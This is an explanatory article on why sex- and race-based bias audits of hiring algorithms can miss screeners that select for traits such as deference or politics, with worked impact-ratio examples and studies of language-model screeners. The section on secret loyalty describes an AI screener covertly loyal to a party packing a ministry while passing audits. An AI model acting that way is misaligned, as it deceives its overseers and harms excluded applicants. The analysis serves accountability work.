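# Why disparate-impact audits of hiring algorithms miss selection for traits such as deference or ideology

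## How hiring algorithms screen people and what a bias audit measures

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks, sorts or rejects job applicants or current employees. The simplest ones count keywords in a résumé, and the newest are large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer written requests. All of them can be called "screeners" because each narrows a pool of people.

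A bias audit measures how often a screener selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. Groups defined by sex or race are called protected groups because the law forbids employers to discriminate on those characteristics. New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain screeners. The audit's main figure is the ratio of two groups' success rates, which is simple to calculate but easy to read too much into.

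### One application, from advertisement to performance review

Software may affect an applicant's chances before she sees the job advertisement. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. The 22 American recruiters interviewed for the study in late 2025 used generative AI well beyond screening, to define the qualifications for a job, draft rubrics for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. The recruiters maintained that the final decision was theirs, but Surati and colleagues conclude that the software had already shaped the information they based it on, and call it an "invisible architect". The sample is small and consists of people who already used these tools, so it shows how AI enters the work but not how often.

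If the insurer searches for candidates instead of waiting for them to apply, the applicant has to appear in the results to be considered. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes how a vacancy goes from the employer to a single analyst, who picks keywords and enters them in a platform. The platform finds and ranks candidates, and the analyst reviews the results and sends the employer a shortlist. The agency has no access to the platform's ranking logic, and nobody records which keywords the analyst chose. Someone left off the shortlist therefore could not find out whether the keywords, the ranking or the analyst's review had excluded her.

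After someone applies, a parser sorts the résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education, and a matching model compares these with the job. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports speeds of about one résumé per second. The software can have a decisive effect without rejecting anyone. An article in the National Law Review points out that if a tool ranks candidates and the recruiter cannot read every résumé, the ranking in effect determines who is eligible. A recruiter may never open the résumé of an applicant ranked 900th out of 1,200.

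At the next stage, assessment, software can score something other than work history. Sharma and Molamohammadi list personality prediction, game-based tests and the analysis of recorded interviews, in which a program may process words, facial expressions and tone of voice. They also cite findings that a headscarf or an object in the background can change the personality score a video system gives. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring process in which applicants have an AI interview before recruiters review their applications, and the recruiters can then read the interview report too. Those recruiters had no fixed rule or rubric for shortlisting, only the application materials and a keyword-based match score, so human review is not necessarily transparent. A hiring manager then interviews the remaining applicants, and one gets an offer.

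If the insurer hires her, software may continue to score her. Employers can buy software that drafts employee evaluations or measures productivity, according to the National Law Review, and such evaluations can lead to raises and promotions. Other products predict who is likely to leave. Evaluation and promotion records can become training data for the next screener, so a preference in those records may carry over into hiring.

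It is uncertain how many employers use algorithmic screeners. Sharma and Molamohammadi give a figure of more than 250 commercial tools, but that counts products on sale, not employers using them. A common claim that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies automate some part of recruitment dates from 2019 and covers automation of any kind, so it is a poor guide to the use of screeners today.

### Models trained on past decisions and models given a prompt

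A developer can build a screener by collecting past applications, labelling each with what happened to the applicant, and fitting a model that predicts the label from the application. The model then scores new applicants by their resemblance to people who succeeded before. It can learn past recruiters' habits, whether or not those habits are relevant to the job. In a well-known case reported in 2018, a résumé-ranking model at Amazon learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

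A general language model can screen applicants without the employer's hiring records. Someone writes a prompt, attaches the job description and the résumé, and asks for a score or a verdict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models in this way. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a callback. The model received the firm's name, the job title, the location and the date of the posting. The prompt contained no hiring criteria, so any standard for judging candidates had to come from the model's training, which neither the employer nor the applicant can inspect.

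Prompts can be more detailed than this. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave several language models six criteria, including relevant experience, skills and seniority, and told them not to judge candidates on nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race. These exclusions did not cover political outlook or temperament. They compared the results with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, using roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Match Score predicted the candidates' success better and produced more even results by race. Its least-favoured racial group did 96% as well as its most-favoured, compared with 81% for the best of the language models.

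Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, the company that sells Match Score, and they used the company's own data. They defined "success" as being advanced or hired by an employer, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with employers' choices rather than validity, the degree to which scores reflect what the job requires. The language models they tested are also well behind current ones. Despite these limitations, the two kinds of screener still differ in that a trained model can reproduce the preferences in an employer's records, while a prompted model can introduce preferences that the employer never had.

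### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law on employment discrimination rests largely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out the two theories of discrimination that the law recognises. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral but falls more harshly on a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody meant it to have that effect. Once a plaintiff has identified such a practice, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

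Disparate impact originates in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. At its Dan River power station in North Carolina, the company had confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the operating departments. It dropped that policy in 1965 but required a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. The opinion cites census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cites another case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the same two.

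The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work, and white employees without diplomas had continued to perform satisfactorily. The Court wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had to justify its requirements because they excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white ones, so the holding is narrower than a ban on every irrelevant criterion.

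### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

*Griggs* left open how large a difference between groups has to be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects or advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The high school figures in *Griggs*, treated as selection rates, give an impact ratio of 12/34, or about 0.35.

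Under the codified guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a gap small enough to pass the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. When the EEOC applied the guidelines to algorithms in 2023, it warned that a tool that passes the test might still be unlawful (Mondaq, *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*).

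If the selection process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to validate each part, meaning to show that it measures something the job requires. So when groups are selected at equal rates, the inquiry tends to end before anyone asks what a tool measures.

The guidelines may not last. The Justice Department has declared them unconstitutional, and on October 16, 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind their interpretive portions, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Employers could still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The impact ratio would also remain in use in New York City, which has written it into its own rules.

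### Working through New York's example

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* illustrates the calculation with an imaginary employer that wants to screen résumés. The vendor gives an independent auditor records from several employers, and the auditor produces this table:

| Sex | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
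| Male | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Female | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |

The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men, which is 48%, and 555 of 1,181 women, which is 47%. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1.00 by definition. The women's ratio is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.979. Selecting 12 more women would have closed the gap, while selecting 102 fewer would have brought the ratio below four-fifths. With groups of this size, chance alone typically produces a gap of a percentage point or two, so the difference in the table is no evidence that the tool treated the sexes differently.

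The auditor repeats the calculation by race and ethnicity, and then for combinations of sex and race. In the example, one combination, Native American women, falls below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. Had it selected eight, their ratio would have been about 0.90, which is why the guidelines warn against relying on small numbers.

The sex table shows that women passed this step about as often as men in these records, so the tool did not shut women out in large numbers. It does not show whether the tool treated equally qualified men and women alike, because it has no column for qualifications. If the women who applied were better qualified on average than the men, equal rates would hide a penalty against women. The table also does not show whether the tool is good at picking claims handlers, since selecting applicants at random would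 produce similar rates for men and women. The records come from several employers, so a bias towards men at one firm could cancel a bias towards women at another. They also cover only one step, and do not include who saw the advertisement or who got the job.

An impact ratio also applies only to the grouping the auditor used to calculate it. In the Eightfold comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.997 by sex, which is almost parity, but the same scores gave a ratio of 0.774 by race. An auditor who looked only at sex would have missed the racial gap, which was found because the candidates had declared their race and could be grouped by it.

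New York's rule contains a second example, in which an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Because the tool scores applicants rather than selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women do, a ratio of 0.82. The auditor can calculate this without knowing what the tool counts as fitting in, which could be patience with customers or a readiness to agree with the boss.

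Neither example has a column for deference or political outlook. The tool in the first example selected 1,222 people and turned down 1,349, and the sex table would look the same whatever else the 1,222 had in common. The table therefore cannot show whether the tool was choosing people for their deference or their politics.

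## What non-demographic steering is and where it has been observed

Non-demographic steering, or "steering" for short, is consistent selection for or against a trait, such as deference or political outlook, that the job does not require and the audit does not use to define protected groups. For example, suppose an insurer's screener gives higher scores to applicants who write deferentially, and deferential writing is equally common among men and women and across races. The screener could turn away most of the outspoken applicants and still select every protected group at about the same rate.

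Each part of the definition excludes something that resembles steering. The preference must be consistent, because random errors do not favour anyone in particular. The audit must not already group people by the trait, because otherwise it could detect the preference. The job must not require the trait, because choosing people for qualities the work demands is selection on merit.

### Random error and consistent preference

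A screener that makes random mistakes rejects different good applicants each time, while one with a consistent preference repeatedly rejects the same kind of person.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how often rewriting a résumé changes the outcome when the applicant's competence stays the same. They invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They produced every résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, a version with AI-style polish, and one with the jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. A program checked that the rewrites had not added skills or dropped required facts, and 505 of the 510 résumés passed.

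Six small open language models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao then checked which of two candidates came out ahead before and after the rewriting. The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and prompt format. The most accurate model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78.1% of the time, but its results changed in 29.6% of comparisons. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally competent people, and moving from a tie to a narrow lead also counted as a change, so not every change hurt a better candidate.

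This is evidence of instability, a serious fault in a screener, but not yet of steering, because the rate of changed results doesn't measure which way they changed. Establishing a consistent preference would take further analysis showing that one style of writing regularly gained and another regularly lost.

A preference can also be consistent without concerning a trait. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between two people in scenarios such as a job promotion or a mortgage application. When being chosen was desirable, most of the models tended to pick whoever came first in the prompt. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), which tested 22 models on paired CVs, also reports a positional bias. Being first on a list is not a trait of the applicant, and an employer can even out the effect by shuffling the order.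 If the list is alphabetical, however, the bias would count as steering, because it would give people called Abbott a lasting advantage over people called Young.

### Proxy discrimination and the limits of the audit's groups

In proxy discrimination, a neutral feature stands in for race or sex. A screener that never receives an applicant's race might still reject people from postcodes where most residents belong to one racial group. An audit by race can catch this because that group's rejection rate will be higher.

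Selection for temperament can have the same result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company whose online games are designed to measure applicants' traits, such as trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. The games contain no overt information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data.

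A conventional audit can therefore detect some trait selection if the trait is more common in one protected group than in another and the auditor analyzes each position separately. Pure steering selects for a trait that is equally common across protected groups, so it produces no difference in their selection rates for the audit to detect.

Whether a preference counts as steering also depends on which groups the audit covers. New York's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so a consistent penalty on disabled applicants would meet the definition of steering, although "non-demographic" describes this penalty poorly. The rejected applicants could seek protection under American disability law, but the audit does not test compliance with it. Title VII offers no comparable protection to people whom a screener rejects for being outspoken.

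### When a job requires the trait

It is often hard to say whether a job requires a trait, because that can depend on how much of the trait a person has and whom they show it to.

Nurses need some agreeableness, the psychologists' term for a tendency to be warm, cooperative and considerate, to do their job well. An employer can reasonably prefer applicants who are patient with frightened people. But a nurse also has to speak up when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, and a very agreeable person may find that harder. A screener that gives more points for more agreeableness, with no upper limit, could therefore go from selecting on merit to steering jobs toward people who avoid conflict with senior staff, all with the same score.

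Obedience seems easier to justify as a job requirement for soldiers, because armies cannot function if soldiers treat orders as optional. But soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, so a screener that favours people who would obey any order goes beyond what the job requires. A questionnaire that covers only whether applicants follow instructions could not distinguish these people from those who would refuse an unlawful order.

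Deference makes auditors and safety inspectors worse at their jobs. An auditor has to question figures that managers would like her to accept, and an inspector may have to close a plant over the owner's objections. An employer might still want deferential people in these posts because they cause less trouble. Their supervisors might also rate them highly, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to favor similar applicants. The employer might never notice a problem, because the people harmed are investors who trusted the accounts or workers in an unsafe plant.

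A preference for party loyalty can be legitimate in one job and not in another. A campaign has good reason to hire canvassers who support its candidate, because they have to persuade voters and handle confidential plans. A career civil servant has to serve governments of different parties, so loyalty to one of them is at best irrelevant and may be a disqualification. Some jobs fall in between. A minister's political adviser works for the government but resembles the canvasser, while the campaign's bookkeeper needs to be discreet and good with figures more than she needs to support the candidate.

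We therefore cannot tell from a screener's preferences alone whether it is steering. We also need to know what the job involves and, ideally, have evidence that people with the trait do it better. An employer's belief that they do is weaker evidence, especially if the employer formed that belief by looking at its current employees.

### Accident, instruction and design

Steering can arise by accident, from past decisions or from a model's general training. An employer may also ask for it, for example by prompting a language model to favour people who will not challenge management. Or a vendor may build it into a product, and the employers who buy the product may not know.

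These origins can be hard to separate. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. According to Bommasani and colleagues, an employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. If the employer chose people whom managers found easy to supervise, the model could learn to recognise that quality, even though the employer had only asked for more people like its best staff. Comparing the employees with random profiles shows how they differ from other people, but not which differences help them do the job.

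### The case for choosing temperament and "fit"

Employers have good reasons to care about more than qualifications. Two claims handlers with identical CVs may differ greatly in how they treat a customer whose house has just burned down. A person who quarrels with everyone can make a team less productive. If employers could only use criteria they had proved necessary, they would have to ignore much of what they learn in interviews. Small firms would have particular difficulty because they hire too few people to prove anything statistically.

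Another argument appeals to freedom. Suppose a bakery owner hires only keen cyclists because she enjoys their company. She may miss out on better bakers, but that is mostly her own loss. The applicants she rejects can apply to other bakeries. They had no right to the job, and it is hard to see why they would have a right to an employer who pursues her own interests efficiently. They would have a better complaint if she had advertised for baking skills alone, because the advertisement would have misled them into spending time on an application.

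This is a strong argument for giving individual employers a good deal of discretion, and it means that steering is not always a wrong that needs correcting. It is less convincing as a defence of telling software to select for "fit". *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested language models with differently worded job advertisements. Culturally coded language about fit led some models to disadvantage non-White candidates, while inclusive language led some to favour them over White candidates. An employer that writes "cultural fit" to mean temperament may therefore get racial discrimination instead.

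### One screener used by many employers

The argument from freedom assumes that the bakery across the road has a different owner with different tastes. If both bakeries use the same screener, the same preference may count against the rejected applicant at both.

The best-known version of this objection comes from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports their argument that "systemic exclusion" by widely used software is unfair to the people it affects even if the software is accurate overall. Hedden and Raghavan, who disagree with them, note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that Creel and Hellman consider the exclusion a problem even when the people excluded do not form a socially salient group. Their objection therefore does not depend on race or sex and applies directly to people who share only a temperament.

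Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics data to see how often this happens, with records of about 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of the applications to a position, and employers typically rejected those applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

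Some applicants would be rejected every time even if the decisions were independent. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues picked a different random applicant for each position and calculated how often all of them would be rejected. The actual rate of total rejection was higher than this for every number of applications. In the same comparison using data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the rate was close to what independent decisions would produce.

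Part of the explanation is that at least 42 pymetrics models served more than one employer and applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so the same results were used for every job they applied to in that period. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that sharing components is enough to increase the number of people whom every system rejects, even if the systems are not identical. If so, the same could happen with screeners from different vendors that run on the same language model.

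Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which applicants did not apply to every job, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The researchers did not test whether the games predicted performance, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuited to most of the jobs.

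Hedden and Raghavan question whether repeated rejection matters in the way critics suppose. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and both firms use the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by both. One candidate is left without a job, but that would also be true if the firms used different rankings. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared screener changes who is left out, not how many. They also doubt that passing the first screen is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

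Hedden and Raghavan's argument is persuasive about how many people are excluded, but steering concerns which people are excluded. They accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, a single shared algorithm is certain to exclude some group completely, whereas a mixture of algorithms may not. They have groups such as races and sexes in mind, but the reasoning also applies to traits. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs and every firm uses the same screener, which ranks the ten most outspoken candidates last, all ten will be unemployed. If some firms instead used screeners that marked down reserved people, a few of the ten would probably find work.

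The dispute suggests that the more widely a screener is used, the more justification its preferences need, though it does not establish that employers should stop choosing people for their temperament. A single baker's liking for cyclists needs very little justification, but the same preference in a product used by 156 employers would need evidence that it relates to the work. Hedden and Raghavan point out one advantage of a shared screener, which is that undesirable patterns are easier to find and remove when they come from a single ranking.

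### Models that favour their own writing

The clearest evidence of a preference that fits the definition concerns how applicants write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widely used. Several language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, produced new versions of each résumé. The study then used the models as evaluators and measured whether each favoured its own version over an equivalent résumé by a person or another model.

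Most of the models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for the quality of the content. On their measure, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. When both versions came from language models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over Llama 3.3's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own.

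Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the screener used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If 20 out of 100 people with human-written résumés made the shortlist, 25 to 32 out of 100 people who used the screener's model would. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

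This preference is consistent, the jobs do not require it, and audits by sex and race do not measure it. It will not affect the impact ratio unless one group uses the favoured model more than another. It is a mild form of steering in one respect, because applicants can change their writing software much more easily than their temperament. Employers can also reduce it. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its choices with those of smaller, less biased models, reduced the preference over human writing by 17% to 63%.

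The shortlists were simulated, and the models are now old. Current models may have less of this bias, or employers' prompts may suppress it. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can have a substantial preference that nobody requested and that is unrelated to the applicant's ability.

### Preferences that change with training and model version

Other experiments have traced hiring preferences to how developers train their models. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) presented 29 language models with fictional candidates for 177 occupations, described by their qualifications, sex, race and disability status. Nine of the models had learned only from large amounts of text. The other 20 had also had alignment training, which adapts a model to follow instructions and conform to human norms.

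The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their unaligned versions and found that alignment had increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and had worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were small. Alignment also made the models several times more responsive to qualifications, so a developer could not leave it out and still have a useful screener.

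Preferences also differ between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models with the same short prompt and pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured the Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. The comparison over time relies heavily on one old model, and the experiment did not test whether alignment training caused the change.

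Bias audits cover race and sex, so neither experiment is evidence of non-demographic steering. They are relevant because an employer could replace one model with a newer one, leave the prompt unchanged, and end up with different hiring preferences. An audit of the old model would then be weak evidence about the new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment data could have similar effects for personality and socioeconomic background, but they did not test this.

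*FairCoder* (2025), which used coding tasks to test how language models score people, provides a little evidence on family background. In its university admissions test, all the models gave higher scores to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. Parents' education is almost never a job requirement, and an audit by race and sex does not record it. The same preference in a hiring screener would be steering, but *FairCoder* does not show that any screener has it.

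### Political outlook and deference

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda and colleagues (2023) gave language models résumés that disclosed characteristics such as race, sex, pregnancy or political affiliation, and asked whether each résumé matched a job category. The models treated race and sex fairly evenly but differed from one another on pregnancy and political affiliation. NYU's summary of the research, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, states that political affiliation caused some incorrect classifications. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) describes the political bias as limited.

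This is weak support for any claim about today's screeners. The models were early versions of Claude, Bard and GPT, and their task was to decide whether a résumé belonged in a category, which is easier than choosing whom to interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* criticises the design because the résumés came from real people with different education, experience and skills, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of race. The same problem could affect the comparison by political affiliation.

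Few newer hiring tests seem to vary an applicant's politics, and related research does not show whether models select for it. *IssueBench* (2025) examined the views that language models express when they help people write about political issues. On 17 of the 20 issues where it compared models with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. A model with a political slant in its writing may or may not mark down applicants from the other side, since judging a résumé is a different task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes prompts that tell a hiring model to disregard political orientation, but these are a precaution, not evidence that the model already had a political preference.

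Published experiments that test whether a hiring screener favours deferential applicants are very hard to find and may not exist. The nearest evidence concerns other traits. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compared how language models and human participants rated people with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. GPT-5's average ratings for benevolence were 4.94 in the high condition and 2.33 in the low one, while the human averages were 3.98 and 2.58, so the model distinguished the two conditions more sharply than people did. This makes it plausible that a language model could separate applicants by temperament, but the result is for ratings of benevolence rather than hiring decisions about deferential applicants.

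That hiring algorithms favour deferential people is a reasonable hypothesis with almost no direct support. Most experiments on hiring software vary names, sex or race, so they would not reveal a preference for people who avoid disagreement. The lack of evidence therefore does not mean that screeners are neutral about deference.

### The fear of secret loyalty

More alarmingly, someone could deliberately make a model favour one side and conceal it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. The paper is about seizures of power, but hiring would be one way to use such a system. A screener secretly loyal to a party could gradually fill a ministry or a police force with the party's supporters while selecting men and women of every race at similar rates.

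This is a warning about what could happen, and none of the hiring experiments above found anything like it. It would be difficult to recognise from a screener's decisions alone. *IssueBench* could not determine what caused the political slant it measured. Similarly, a test that found a screener favouring one party's supporters would not show whether someone had put the preference there or it had come from the training data without anyone intending it.

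## Why equal selection rates across groups can hide selection for a trait

An audit by sex and race can miss steering because a selection rate depends on how many members of a group the screener selects, not on which ones. Many different ways of choosing people produce the same rates, and some of them favour people with a particular trait. A bias audit's table depends only on each group's selection rate, so an auditor who has only the table cannot tell whether the screener favours the trait.

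The first premise follows from how auditors calculate the figures. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) discusses the four-fifths rule and the more rigorous tests that courts use to check whether a gap could be due to chance. All of these tests compare selection rates, so they need only each applicant's group and whether the screener selected her. They don't use any measure of how well she would have done the job, which an employer cannot observe for the people it turns away.

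Counting the possible selections shows why the second premise holds. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the insurer, and its screener selects 100 of each. The number of ways to choose 100 women from 500 has 108 digits, and all of them produce the same line in the table. The 100 women selected could be those who would make the best claims handlers, those who would make the worst, or those who are least willing to contradict a manager.

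### How a preference affects a group's selection rate

A little algebra establishes the third premise. Suppose the screener selects a share *a* of the people who have a trait and a share *b* of everyone else, whatever their sex or race. If a share *p* of a group has the trait, the group's selection rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to:

*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)

Everyone has at least a chance *b* of being selected, and people with the trait have an extra chance of *a* − *b*, so the group's selection rate rises with the share of its members who have the trait.

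Suppose a screener selects a fraction *a* of applicants who have a trait and a fraction *b* of those who don't, regardless of group. If the trait's share is *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in another, the groups' selection rates differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*a* − *b*). Equal rates may therefore mean that the trait does not affect selection (*a* = *b*) or that it is equally common in both groups (*p*₁ = *p*₂). In the second case, the rates stay equal however strongly the screener selects for the trait.

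Suppose that half of the insurer's 1,000 applicants are deferential, and that the screener selects 32% of the deferential people and 8% of the rest. If deference is equally common in both sexes, the screener selects 80 of the 250 deferential women and 20 of the other 250, or 20% of all women. The figures for men are the same, so the impact ratio is 1.00 and an audit by sex would show no disparity. Yet 160 of the 200 people selected are deferential, and the same calculation for people with and without the trait gives a "trait ratio" of 8/32, or 0.25.

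Any test can miss traits it doesn't measure. An audit by sex also fails to detect a preference for fast typists, but it is still useful evidence about how the screener treats women and men. This limitation only affects what else we can infer from a pass.

### Traits that are more common in one group

A more serious objection is that traits are rarely spread evenly between protected groups, so an audit will detect some steering after all.

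Agreeableness is probably the closest trait to deference that psychologists routinely measure. Women score higher than men on average, by a difference psychologists usually describe as small to moderate, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Suppose the scores of each sex follow a bell curve, and the top half of all applicants count as agreeable. About 55% of women and 45% of men would then be agreeable if the average difference were a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 60% and 40% if it were half.

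Deference may not follow the same pattern, but these figures are a reasonable guide to what an audit could detect. If the screener still selects 32% of deferential people and 8% of the rest, the results are:

| Deferential women | Deferential men | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Trait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 45% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
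| 60% | 40% | 22.4% | 17.6% | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The screener passes the four-fifths rule when 55% of women and 45% of men are deferential, and fails when the shares are 60% and 40%. The ratio of their selection rates crosses 0.8 at about 59% and 41%.

With shares of 55% and 45%, even the strongest possible preference for deference would not by itself make the screener fail the rule. If the screener rejected everyone who was not deferential, *b* would be zero and the impact ratio would equal the ratio of the two shares, 45/55, or about 0.82, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

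With enough data, tests of statistical significance can detect gaps that the four-fifths rule misses. With 1,000 applicants, the 55/45 case gives 106 women and 94 men, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 applicants and the same percentages, the gap would be about three times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. Raghavan and Kim note that large datasets can reveal even small biases that may not justify legal action. A big employer that ran a significance test might notice a gap between the sexes, but it would still have to find the cause.

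The objection is stronger for politics and race in the United States, where Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to support the Democratic Party. Suppose that 80% of a firm's Black applicants and 40% of its white applicants lean Democratic, and that its screener selects 8% of Democratic-leaning applicants and 32% of the rest. It would select 12.8% of the Black applicants and 22.4% of the white ones, an impact ratio of 0.57. An audit by race would probably detect a strong partisan preference if the firm had plenty of applicants of both races.

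Other signals on a résumé can also differ between groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and produced 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups in Singapore. Language models scored 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1 at identifying the applicant's sex, relying mainly on hobbies and activities. They relied mainly on languages to identify ethnicity. When the models acted as recruiters, they tended to favour the additions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical examples, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary hobbies would probably reveal less. The results still show how selecting for certain hobbies could produce a gap between men's and women's selection rates that an audit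 would find.

The objection therefore holds when a screener selects strongly for a trait that differs a lot between protected groups. But the auditor would describe the problem as one of sex or race. In the 60/40 case, the auditor would report that the screener disadvantages men, and the vendor would try to close the gap between men and women, which it could do without reducing the screener's preference for deferential people.

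### How a vendor can pass and keep the preference

Vendors have tested and adjusted their products in this way for years. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact. Those that made concrete claims focused on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics described building a model and testing it. If it failed, they removed or gave less weight to features closely correlated with a protected characteristic, then tested it again. The survey dates from April 2019, so it is better evidence of how the practice began than of what vendors do now.

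Raghavan and colleagues suggest that vendors use the method because their clients then don't have to validate the model under the Uniform Guidelines, as long as it passes the four-fifths rule.

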